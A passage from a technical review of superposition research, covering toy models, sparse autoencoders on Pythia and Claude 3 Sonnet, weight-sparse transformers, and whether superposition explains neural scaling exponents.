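| p | Result |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.05 | All six features have separate directions, in a hexagon |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merges into a single direction |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs merge |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs merge |
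| Above 0.5 | The solution is close to principal component analysis |

A merged direction stores the sum of the two features and loses the difference between them, so a researcher looking for the original features in such a model would find only their sum. The experiments also imply that polysemantic neurons don't combine features at random, so researchers can't expect to identify these neurons by training two models and looking for neurons that differ.

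### Jumps in training and attacks on the input

During training, features jumped from one dimensionality to another, sometimes swapping places, and the loss dropped suddenly at these jumps. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of large models consist of many small jumps like these. They examined only a few striking cases.

They also found a possible link to adversarial examples, inputs that someone has changed slightly to cause a large error. In a model with superposition, the reading of an important feature includes a little of many others. An attacker can change each of those other features slightly so that the effects add up. As superposition formed, the models became more than three times as vulnerable to changes of up to a tenth of the size of an average input, and the increase closely followed the number of features per dimension. But there are good explanations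 of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition, and the researchers were reluctant to guess how much of the problem superposition causes in practice.

### Computing absolute values with too few neurons

The middle layer of the basic model has no activation function, so nothing pushes its features to line up with single entries of h. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the middle layer and trained the network to compute a function of its inputs.

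The network had to output the absolute value of every feature, with strengths now between −1 and 1. Two neurons can do this for one feature, as in the Pizza algorithm. With three features and six neurons, the network learned exactly this solution. The main experiment had 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for 20 features at two neurons each. Each feature was 80 per cent as important as the one before.

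| p | Neurons in the trained network |
|---|---|
| 1 and 0.3 | Each responds to a single feature |
| 0.1 | A few are slightly polysemantic |
| 0.03 and 0.01 | A growing group is highly polysemantic |
| 0.001 | All are highly polysemantic |

At intermediate values of p, neurons for the most important features tended to respond to nothing else, while others in the same layer responded to many of the less important features. Many polysemantic neurons had one large weight and several small ones, so they were most active for one feature and only weakly active for the rest. This resembles language models, where some neurons seem to have a single meaning until researchers examine their weaker activations.

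In a smaller network, the researchers traced how two features, *a* and *b*, could share a neuron. The neuron takes in *a* with a weight of 2 and *b* with a weight of −1/2, and its output weights are 1/2 for *a* and 2 for *b*. If *a* = 1, the neuron's value is 2, so it correctly adds 1 to the output for *a* but also adds 4 to the output for *b*, which should be 0. If *b* = −1, the neuron's value is 1/2, so it correctly adds 1 to the output for *b* and adds only 1/4 to the output for *a*. Nearly all the interference falls on *b*. Another neuron corrects it by strongly reducing the output for *b* whenever *a* is positive, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into 0.

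The experiment shows that a model can learn to compute with shared neurons. It doesn't measure how much more a model can compute with superposition, because changing p also changes the difficulty of the task, so the losses are not comparable.

### Why computing takes more width than storing

Taking an absolute value is a very limited computation because it never combines features. Hänni and colleagues studied a network that has to combine them. Its input is a set of features that are each 0 or 1, and it has to compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 only if both features are active. One neuron can do this for one pair, since ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. With a separate neuron for each pair, a network would need 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

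Their more efficient design connects each neuron to a random selection of features and gives it a bias of −1, so that it becomes active when at least two of its features are. Averaging the neurons connected to both features in a pair indicates whether both are active. Other pairs activate some of these neurons too, but the average stays close to the right answer if few features are active at a time. Even if the inputs are in superposition, the number of neurons needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, ignoring logarithmic factors.

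Those factors can be enormous. In a version with separate inputs, the bound includes the eighth power of a logarithm, a factor that Shi and colleagues put at about 25 billion for a million features. The result therefore describes how the requirement grows but doesn't estimate what a real network would need. Errors also accumulate across layers, so Hänni and colleagues had to add layers to reduce the interference.

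Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing features generally takes far more width than storing them. If only a few of M features are active at a time, the number of dimensions needed to store them grows with log M, while the number of neurons needed to compute them grows at least as fast as √(M log M). Ignoring constant factors, a million features would take about 20 dimensions to store and about 4,500 neurons to compute.

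The proof counts how many settings of the weights one architecture needs to be able to compute any list of M ANDs. A given set of M pairs can appear in M! orders, and each order needs its own setting. Specifying one of M! settings takes about M log M bits. A fixed number of layers with *n* neurons each has on the order of *n*² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, *n*² must be at least on the order of M log M. Storing features avoids this requirement because the same nearly perpendicular directions work for any set of features. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network that comes close to their lower limit.

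Shi and colleagues caution that the limit applies to an architecture that must be able to handle every task in the family. A network for one fixed task can be smaller. For example, the network for all pairwise ANDs always computes the same list of outputs, so its weights don't have to record which task was chosen.

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how wide the stored vector has to be if each AND has its own output unit. With k active features out of m, and k growing much more slowly than m, the required width is between 2k log m and 16k log m, depending on whether the average number of errors must vanish or only the chance of any error, and on how well one sets the thresholds. A compact vector can therefore hold enough information for all the ANDs, but this width does not include the units that compute them.

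It is less clear whether ordinary training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues describe several studies of a network with 50 neurons that had to apply ReLU to each of 100 features. Braun and colleagues found that it did better than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the others, apparently by sharing neurons. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the architecture had added a mixture of the features to the target, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixture. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network on the task without the mixture, it handled half the features and ignored the rest. The network shared its neurons among all the features only when they replaced the squared error with a higher power, which penalises large errors more. With the fourth power, each feature used five to seven neurons. Squared error did lead to sharing in the absolute-value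 experiment, so the outcome depends on the task as well as the loss.

Hänni and colleagues proved that one can read off the AND of any pair of features from a wide enough layer with random weights. A successful probe for a combination of features is therefore weak evidence that a real network learned to compute that combination.

### What the authors expected to generalise

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues could only compare their model with what researchers had already noticed about neurons in larger networks, and the comparison was favourable. For example, clean and polysemantic neurons often occur in the same layer. The later layers of the image model InceptionV1 also have more polysemantic neurons, which fits the model if the more abstract features there are rarer. But Elhage and colleagues knew about these observations beforehand, so the matches don't count as successful predictions.

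*Toy Models of Superposition* predicts that superposition and the mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons are likely to generalise to real networks, and that the link to adversarial examples might too. It presents the geometry and the learning dynamics as much less certain to generalise. It describes some of the geometry as "too elegant to be true" and probably at least partly a quirk of the toy model.

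## Turning the superposition model into sparse autoencoders

If a language model stores features in superposition, a list of its neurons is not a list of its features. Elhage and colleagues wanted a list of features mainly for safety. With a complete one, researchers could check whether any feature linked to deception takes part in a given circuit, and they might notice dangers that nobody had thought to test for. The 2022 paper proposes three ways to get such a list:

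- Train a model that has no superposition, so that its neurons are its features.
- Train an ordinary model and work out the overlapping feature directions afterwards.
- Combine the two, by training a model with less superposition and then working out the directions that still overlap.

The first approach was easy in the toy models, where a penalty on the middle layer's activations removed superposition but raised the loss. Elhage and colleagues expected performance to suffer much more in language models, where so many features are rare that superposition may let a network perform like a far larger one. The second approach leaves the model unchanged, but the researcher has to find both the directions and how strongly each one is active on every input. Mathematicians call this problem dictionary learning or sparse coding, and neuroscientists had used such methods since the 1990s to study the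 visual cortex.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The toy model compresses a long list of features, x, into a short vector, h, and then reads the features back. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from h, the activations of some layer, and tries to recover the long list without ever seeing it. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this version:

f = ReLU(E(h − c) + b)

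h′ = Df + c

The encoder E turns the activations into f, a longer list of strengths. The decoder D turns f back into an approximation of the activations. Each column of D is a candidate feature direction, and together the columns form the dictionary. The vectors b and c are biases. Training lowers the average of

L = |h − h′|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second, called an L1 penalty, penalises every active candidate in proportion to its strength, and λ controls how large this penalty is. The columns of D must have length 1, since otherwise the network could halve all the strengths and double the lengths of the directions, which would halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction.

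The triangle from the superposition model, in which three features share two dimensions, shows what the penalty does. The features' directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose only the first feature is active, with a strength of 2, so that h = (2, 0). If the encoder uses the same three directions and no biases, its readings are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU changes them to 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns (2, 0). But strengths of 3, 1 and 1 would give the same h, because the three directions add up to zero. The penalty favors the true strengths, for which it is 2λ rather than 5λ.

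The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strength, even in the simple case of a single feature. If the true strength is 2 and λ is 1, the loss is (2 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = 1.5.

### A test on features the researchers had made up

The dictionary with the lowest training loss is not guaranteed to be the true one. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (December 2022), Sharkey, Braun and Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture tested whether it is. They thought an autoencoder might well reconstruct activations accurately with the wrong directions.

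They generated 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space to serve as features. Each synthetic activation was a weighted sum of about five of them. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The activations did not come from a trained network, so the test covered only the second half of the problem, getting features out of superposition.

To score a dictionary, they compared directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For each true feature they found the learned direction with the highest cosine, then averaged these values over all the true features:

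MMCS = average over true features g of (highest cos(g, d) among learned directions d)

MMCS stands for mean max cosine similarity. A perfect dictionary scores 1, regardless of the order of its columns. A dictionary of 512 random directions in this space would score about 0.2.

The autoencoder recovered the true features almost completely, provided the penalty was between roughly 0.03 and 0.3. With a lower penalty, it could reconstruct the activations well and still have the wrong directions. With a higher one, too few candidates were active. Dictionary size mattered less. Sizes from one to eight times the true number of features worked, although the score declined slowly as the dictionary grew.

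Larger dictionaries also needed larger penalties, which made good settings harder to find. This was at least partly because the researchers had divided the penalty by the number of candidates, so doubling the dictionary's size halved the penalty on each active candidate. In a later review of the post, Sharkey called that choice "pretty silly".

Other researchers soon replicated the toy result, including Trenton Bricken at Anthropic.

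### A language model that didn't look like the toy data

The true features of a real model are unknown, so Sharkey, Braun and Millidge looked for signs of a good dictionary that didn't depend on knowing them. They found three that worked on the toy data, then applied them to the MLP activations of a six-layer language model with 31 million weights that they had trained on Wikipedia.

| Sign | Toy data | Language model |
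|---|---|---|
| Candidates that are never active | Appear when the dictionary is too large or the penalty too high | None, even in the largest dictionaries |
| Loss as the penalty rises | Stays flat over the range of good penalties, then jumps | No clear optimum |
| Agreement between dictionaries of different sizes | Highest near the right size and penalty | Low, with often quite different features |

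The last sign is based on the idea that only one of the many possible dictionaries is right, so two good dictionaries should agree.

The mismatch had many possible causes. The dictionaries might have been too small or not fully trained. The real activations might contain noise, or a feature might be spread over a range of directions rather than one. The toy data also had only two features per dimension, and its feature directions could have negative entries, whereas MLP activations are mostly positive.

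The absence of inactive candidates, taken at face value, implied more than 100,000 features in a model with a 256-dimensional residual stream. The post called this very weak evidence, but Sharkey later regretted publishing the number because many readers took it too seriously.

The slides for *Minor sparse coding update*, which cover work from early 2023, show a much closer match. The toy data now had eight features per dimension instead of two, and the features' frequencies followed a power law. The language model was tiny, with a 16-dimensional residual stream and 64 neurons in the MLP layer under study. The team suspected that it had badly undertrained the earlier autoencoders, but it had changed both the toy data and the language model, so the better match doesn't confirm that explanation.

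This time the tentative estimate was 512 to 1,024 features, about 600 of them easy to label. One was active on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", and another on units of time or distance. The researchers marked six of 31 randomly sampled features as polysemantic or possibly so. Some of the rest also combined unrelated things, such as the word "parking" and the token "Im".

### Pythia's residual stream

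Sharkey then supervised a larger project, published as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). The team mainly studied the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. Their autoencoder was simpler than the one above because it had no decoder bias and used the same weights, transposed, for the encoder and the decoder.

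They had thousands of features to label, so they automated the work. GPT-4 read passages in which a feature was active and wrote a description of it. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity in other passages, and the correlation between predicted and actual activity was the feature's score. The first five features in one layer's dictionary give an idea of the range:

| GPT-4's description | Score |
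|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

On average, the features scored much higher than individual dimensions of the residual stream, random directions or principal components. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. The scoring method may be part of the reason, since late features are often easier to explain by what they make the model predict than by the text that activates them.

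Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the features. One feature was active on certain apostrophes, and ablating it mainly lowered the logit of a following "s", as in "let's". For indirect object identification, they copied feature values from a run with one name into a run with another. They needed to copy fewer features than principal components to change the output by a given amount.

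The dictionaries still missed a lot. When the researchers replaced the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 40 is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among 40 equally likely tokens. The method also worked less well on MLP layers, where so many candidate features never activated that the remaining ones could be fewer than the neurons.

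In the toy data, the reconstruction loss stayed flat over a range of penalties before it jumped, which helped to identify the right penalty. In Pythia, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no such jump. Cunningham and colleagues took this as some evidence that no single decomposition is the correct one.

### One layer, 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic chose an even simpler model, a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons, which they called "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". After training it, they trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations. The autoencoders' dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they mostly analyzed one with 4,096.

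One feature in that dictionary responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active. When the feature's activation is above 5, 98 per cent of the tokens are Arabic script. No neuron matches this feature. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part.

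The autoencoder is trained only on activations, so its features might reflect patterns in the text that the model never uses. To rule this out for the Arabic feature, Bricken and colleagues subtracted it from the activations, and the model became worse at predicting Arabic. They also fixed the feature at its maximum value while the model continued a list of numbers, and the continuation changed in line with their interpretation. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a feature whose activity correlated with that of the Arabic feature at 0.91.

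These examples were hand-picked. For a broader test, one of the researchers rated the interpretability of a sample of features and neurons on a scale from 0 to 14, without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons.

To estimate how much of the layer the dictionary captures, Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and, separately, set them to zero. The reconstruction raised the loss 21 per cent as much as zeroing did, so the dictionary recovered 79 per cent of the layer's contribution. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 features, recovered 94.5 per cent. These percentages make the dictionaries look better than they are, because a network with a zeroed layer is a very weak baseline. They note that training a new transformer with a small MLP could produce similarly high figures.

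Interpretable features don't by themselves show that a model has learned anything, either. When the team shuffled the transformer's weights at random, an autoencoder still found many single-token features. These were so easy to describe that the automated scores were higher than for the trained model, though the human scores were lower. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later reported similar automated scores for random and trained transformers of several sizes.

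### Features that split

In the toy data there was a right number of features. In the one-layer model, larger dictionaries kept finding finer distinctions. The 512-feature dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. The 4,096-feature dictionary had three:

- One responds mostly to letters.
- Another responds mostly to digits. It gives less support than the first to a digit coming next, because the tokeniser would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token.
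- The third responds to base64 that encodes readable text.

The dictionary with 16,384 features had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They suggest the model stores families of related features in very similar directions, and a small dictionary represents each family with a single entry. If so, the exact size of the dictionary matters less than the toy tests implied. Splitting might also explain part of the 2022 mismatch, in which dictionaries of different sizes did not match and no candidate was ever inactive.

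Features in the superposition model could occur together, but they didn't affect later predictions, so two features couldn't resemble each other by making the same tokens more likely. Bricken and colleagues concluded that their earlier theory missed an important part of the problem.

### What the toy experiments contributed

Both 2023 papers used the basic recipe from the synthetic test, a single hidden layer with an L1 penalty and more candidate features than dimensions. Cunningham and colleagues say that the earlier post motivated their work. Bricken and colleagues also tried classic dictionary-learning algorithms, some of them on toy problems. They chose an autoencoder because it can handle billions of samples and because it computes its features much as an MLP layer would. A more powerful algorithm might extract features that the model itself cannot access.

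The bias c came from toy problems. When the researchers gave their synthetic activations a constant offset, the autoencoder failed to show the pattern seen in earlier tests. It worked once they subtracted a learned bias before the encoder and added it back after the decoder. They describe toy models with known features as "crucial to our early progress", because they could not measure on a real model whether a dictionary was right.

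Other choices came from experience with the language model. More training data made the features sharper. Separate encoder and decoder weights helped when features had similar directions, because the encoder could use directions that were further apart to distinguish them. In a replication published with the paper, Nanda found that the median cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder directions was only 0.5. The team also reset candidate features that had stopped activating, setting them to match inputs the autoencoder reconstructed badly.

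Modular addition seems to have played little part in this work. Cunningham and colleagues cite nothing on modular addition or grokking. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge suggested later testing their method on a transformer trained on an algorithmic task, which might have fewer features than one trained on text, but they didn't mention modular addition. Nanda worked on both subjects, but the replication came after the method existed. Work on the two toy models shares a research community and the general aim of reverse-engineering networks, which is a weaker connection than one having led to the other.

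### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

After the one-layer model, the main obstacle to studying larger models was compute. Bricken and colleagues calculated that a dictionary with 100 features per neuron would need about 20 billion weights for an MLP layer of 10,000 neurons. Many of its features would be so rare that the autoencoder might have to process a large part of the model's training text to find them. They thought the autoencoder could take more compute to train than the model itself.

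In 2024, Anthropic's researchers applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. The method had its first test, on 512 invented features, about a year and a half earlier. That test showed only that sparse autoencoders could work if activations really are sparse sums of fixed directions. Researchers can't check the results on Claude the same way, because nobody knows which features the model actually has.

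### A neuron with two meanings and no superposition

Anthropic had meanwhile given up on the first strategy, which was to train models without superposition. It had trained networks with increasingly sparse activations, until only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

Bricken and colleagues explain why using a network with a single neuron that is either on or off. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next token. The neuron can't distinguish all four, so training has to settle which of them turn it on.

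| Neuron is on for | Prediction when on | Prediction when off | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | A, with certainty | B, C or D, at 1/3 each | ¼ × 0 + ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82 |
| A and B | A or B, at 1/2 each | C or D, at 1/2 each | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

Training favours a neuron with two unrelated meanings because it gives a lower loss. Dividing the possibilities evenly gives the network more information about the next token than identifying one of them perfectly.

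The result depends on the loss function. Under squared error, the first option has a loss of ¾ × 2/3 = 1/2 and the second also has a loss of 1/2, so the polysemantic neuron has no advantage. The superposition models of 2022 used squared error, while language models train on the logarithmic loss in the table. The toy models therefore made the first strategy look more promising than it was, because they left out the pressure that makes it fail. Sparse autoencoders avoid the problem because they reconstruct activations with squared error, even when the model they analyse uses logarithmic loss.

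Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture can't produce fully monosemantic language models. Their one-neuron example can't prove such a general claim. It shows that a model with too few neurons may benefit from sharing them among features, and their experiments confirm this for sparse activations.

### Sparse weights instead of sparse activations

In 2025, OpenAI's researchers returned to the first strategy with a different restriction. In the sparsest models of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. After each training step, the researchers keep the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They also limit activations mildly, letting one in four be nonzero. Because the number of nonzero weights stays fixed, they can make the network much wider, so its features can be spread across more neurons.

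Each neuron then has few connections, and people can follow some of them by hand. One circuit determines whether a piece of Python text should end with a single or double quotation mark. In an early MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records which kind it is. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections.

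Another circuit, found in a specially simplified model, counts how deeply one list is nested inside another by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realised that this should fail on long lists, where extra tokens dilute the average. The simplified model did fail on them, and the prediction also held for ordinary models of similar ability.

The team chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day of work on each. When it checked the nodes against general training text, only some had a single meaning. So the sparse models are consistent with Anthropic's conclusion about full monosemanticity, but they show that training can make a network much easier to read without meeting that standard.

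In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) measured this for single weights. They had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters. They then ablated the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and then only where it applied. If the rule is good, the first ablation should preserve the model's performance and the second should damage it. They repeated the test on ten fresh samples of text and counted only weights whose rules passed reliably.

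| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's weight-sparse model, trained on Python | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model with the same architecture, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison, and there sparsity raised the share about sixfold. Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable short description.

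This approach makes models much less efficient, as Elhage and colleagues had expected. At a fixed size, sparser weights make a model easier to interpret but worse at prediction. Larger models do better on both, but the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models are so inefficient to train and run that OpenAI's team doesn't expect them ever to match the most capable models.

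The team therefore also tried something closer to the third strategy, training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. Each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations. Unlike the features in an ordinary dictionary, these come with a network that computes one from another. The results are preliminary.

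### Uses and successors in 2026

By then, researchers no longer treated a dictionary of features as a complete explanation of a model. In the review of the 2022 post, Sharkey had already listed the main gaps. An autoencoder finds directions that are easy to separate, which may not be the ones the network computes with. It may also divide them too finely, and it doesn't explain how features affect one another.

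Google DeepMind's team came to value sparse autoencoders mostly for exploration. Researchers still usually test new versions on synthetic features first, as they did with the original.

Anthropic's circuit tracing, which was used in the analysis of 36 + 59, connects features into circuits using a sparse network that approximates what the MLPs compute. An SAE, by contrast, only reconstructs the activations it receives.

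Parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq and colleagues tried on a four-layer model, extends the idea of a dictionary to a model's weights by splitting them into components. This addresses the network's computation more directly, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the components might reflect the objective used to find them as well as the model. The same doubt applies to a sparse autoencoder's features, which depend on the dictionary's size and the penalty on each active entry.

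## Testing the superposition model's predictions in language models

A language model could store more features than it has dimensions without storing them the way the 2022 toy model does, so finding overlapping features in a language model shows only that superposition occurs. To show that the toy model describes language models, researchers need to test a prediction that depends on how the toy model arranges its features and how much error their overlap causes.

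### Neurons in the Pythia models

Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence that superposition exists at all. Shi and colleagues point out that a network can have polysemantic neurons even when all its features are at right angles, if the feature directions don't line up with the neurons. Polysemantic neurons also appear in networks with more than enough capacity to represent each feature separately. People also see patterns easily. In a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, the inputs that most activated a random direction had a coherent theme about as often as those that most activated a real neuron.

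Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for groups of neurons that together identify a feature. They used sparse probes, linear classifiers that read only k neurons, and varied k to see how many neurons it takes to identify each feature. They probed for more than 100 features in the MLP layers of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

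In early layers, many neurons respond to a large collection of unrelated phrases. Several such neurons jointly represent the phrase "social security". Each is also active for other phrases, but if those differ from neuron to neuron, the combination still identifies the right one. There are far more possible phrases than neurons, so sharing neurons lets a model represent more phrases. The weights also suggest that early layers share neurons in this way. In toy models, neurons that share features tend to have large input weights and negative biases, and Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern much more in the first quarter of Pythia's MLP layers than in the rest.

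Middle layers contained neurons that seemed to be dedicated to one broad property, such as whether the text is Python code. This fits the toy model, which predicts a mixture of shared and dedicated neurons. But it's hard to establish that a neuron has only one meaning. If the test data contrast politicians' names with random words, for example, a neuron for people in general will look like a neuron for politicians. Gurnee and colleagues say their methods can't yet show conclusively that a neuron has a single meaning.

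Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, as expected if extra width relieves the shortage of neurons. Individually, some features gained a neuron of their own, some split into finer features, and many stayed the same or changed with no clear pattern.

### From overlap to a scaling law

A language model's loss falls roughly as a power law as the model grows, meaning that the part of the loss that depends on size is proportional to 1/size^a for some fixed exponent a. With an exponent of 1, doubling the size halves that part of the loss. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) asked whether superposition could explain the exponent, which allows the toy model's prediction to be checked against a measured value.

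They kept the toy model's architecture and made all features equally important, but let some occur more often than others. In many runs, the activation probability of the i-th most common feature was proportional to 1/i^α, so frequencies fall more steeply when α is larger. Their largest models had 10,240 features and a width m of between 8 and 1,024 dimensions.

Liu and colleagues also changed the training to control the amount of superposition. Ordinary weight decay shortens every feature's direction, and the model then keeps roughly the m most common features and drops the others. They call this weak superposition. When they replaced the decay with a term that pulls each direction towards length 1, the model represented every feature, which they call strong superposition.

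Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the dropped features and is close to

4/3 × (sum of the activation probabilities of all dropped features)

where 4/3 is the average square of an active feature's strength. If the frequencies follow a power law with α above 1, this sum falls as 1/m^(α − 1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width would still leave 87 per cent of the loss. If the frequencies don't follow a power law, neither does the loss.

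Under strong superposition, the loss comes from interference instead, and geometry determines how fast it falls. For two directions of length 1 in an m-dimensional space, we can choose the axes so that the first direction lies along the first axis. Their overlap is then the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of the second direction's m coordinates add up to 1, so if it has no preferred orientation, each square is 1/m on average.

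A careful arrangement can't do much better than a random one. For n directions of length 1, the average squared overlap is at least

(n − m) / (m(n − 1))

With 10,240 features, this is 0.0099 in 100 dimensions and 0.0049 in 200. The toy model's loss is a squared error, so it should halve too.

In the strong regime, the fitted exponents approximately matched the prediction. They were 1.01 when feature frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 when they followed a power law and 0.89 when they fell linearly. The prediction fails if a few features are much more common than the rest. Above α = 1.5, the exponent rises to about 2(α − 1), which Liu and colleagues observed but did not derive.

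### Four families of open models

To apply this to language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature. The unembedding has one direction per token, so a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens has to fit into at most a few thousand dimensions. They examined models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion weights.

Every token's direction had a length well above zero, so by their definition the models are in strong superposition. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, but the data were so noisy that they didn't fit a line. For the loss, they measured each model on four collections of text and fitted

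loss = C/m^a + constant

with a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection. This gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, imply 0.88 ± 0.06.

Token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1. At that α, the toy model predicts that loss falls as a power law in width with an exponent of 1 under strong superposition, and that it barely improves with width under weak superposition. If tokens are the right features to count, the exponent measured in language models clearly favours strong superposition.

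The finding that every token has a direction is less informative. A language model may have to produce any token in its vocabulary, so it can hardly leave any without a direction, and with fewer dimensions than tokens, the directions must overlap. Liu and colleagues also obtained strong superposition in the toy model by using a training term that language models don't use, and they leave open why language models develop strong superposition without it.

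### What a matching exponent leaves open

Shi and colleagues object that these measurements cover only the output layer, not the features of the middle layers, which the toy model was meant to explain. An exponent near 1 could also arise without superposition. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier model in which many parts of a network do the same job with independent errors, and averaging those errors makes the loss fall as 1/m. They think this model applies mainly to networks with excess capacity.

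Depth is another complication, because the wider models in these families usually have more layers as well. A fit to width alone gives width the credit for both. In a later position paper, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, separate the two:

loss = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + constant

Here τ measures training time and ℓ is the number of layers. The formula fits the Pythia and Chinchilla models well. But Liu and Gore fixed the exponents beforehand and fitted only the coefficients, so the result is consistent with 1/m but isn't a new measurement of it. They also describe the more common view that the loss follows a power law because the frequencies of skills or facts in the data follow one.

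Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, avoided the problem with depth by changing only the width. They trained five "student" models of different widths, all with the same 24 layers as Pythia-410M, to imitate that model's predictions. A loss of zero would mean that a student matched the predictions exactly.

| Width | 128 | 256 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
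| Final loss | 1.320 | 1.008 | 0.733 | 0.652 | 0.586 |

The fitted exponent was 0.47, about half of what the toy model predicts under strong superposition. A curve that falls as 1/m and passes through the first and last points would give 0.90 at width 256, well below the measured 1.008. Sarkar and Deka attribute the losses to dropped features rather than interference. They estimate that the narrowest student has room for only 3,446 of the 28,665 features they counted in the original model using a sparse autoencoder.

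The experiment has a serious weakness, however. The widest student has the same width and depth as the original, so it could in principle have copied the original exactly. Its remaining loss of 0.586 must therefore come largely from limited training. The students were trained on about half a billion tokens, and the original on more than 280 billion. Sarkar and Deka also calculated the number of dropped features from a formula and did not observe which ones were missing. Their probes for six broad properties, such as French or legal text, worked about as well in the narrowest student as in the original. The formula's accuracy is unclear even for the toy model, because the abstract gives a median accuracy above 93 per cent, while the main text gives an average error of 93.9 per cent.

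Dropped features and a 1/m law can both occur in the same toy model. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained it on 10,000 equally common features and varied the width. In narrow models, some features had almost no direction at all, and the loss fell only slowly with width. Above a critical width, every feature had a direction and the loss fell as 1/m. If E features are active at a time on average, the critical width grows in proportion to

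E × ln(n/E)

For E = 50 and n = 10,000, the critical width is about 265, up to a constant factor. When some features are rarer than others, the model represents the rare ones last and the critical width is larger. Nobody knows E or n for a language model's internal features, so we can't yet use the theory to determine whether a given model is above or below the critical width.

Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the statistics of the features change. Researchers could train models that differ only in width, measure the overlaps between features in their middle layers, and calculate the expected losses before looking at the real ones. A second test could vary the number of active features. In Guo and colleagues' toy model, doubling that number roughly doubles the loss well below the critical width and increases the loss about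 three and a half times well above it. Language model losses that matched the calculated values in both tests would be much better evidence for interference as the mechanism than a matching exponent.

### When overlap helps

The original toy model's few experiments with correlated features used simple artificial groups. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of autoencoder on lists of the words in passages from Wikipedia. Each of 10,000 common words is a feature, with a value of 1 if the word is present and 0 if not. The true features are therefore known, and the correlations between them are realistic because they come from real text.

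A small example shows what correlation changes. Suppose that texts about tennis tournaments mention either "Wimbledon" or "Roland-Garros", never both, and always contain the word "tennis". No other text contains any of these words. A network has to store the three words in two dimensions. It can put "tennis" midway between the two tournaments, at 60 degrees to each. If w, r and t are the values for "Wimbledon", "Roland-Garros" and "tennis", and each direction has a squared length of ⅔, the readings are

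w′ = ⅔w − ⅓r + ⅓t

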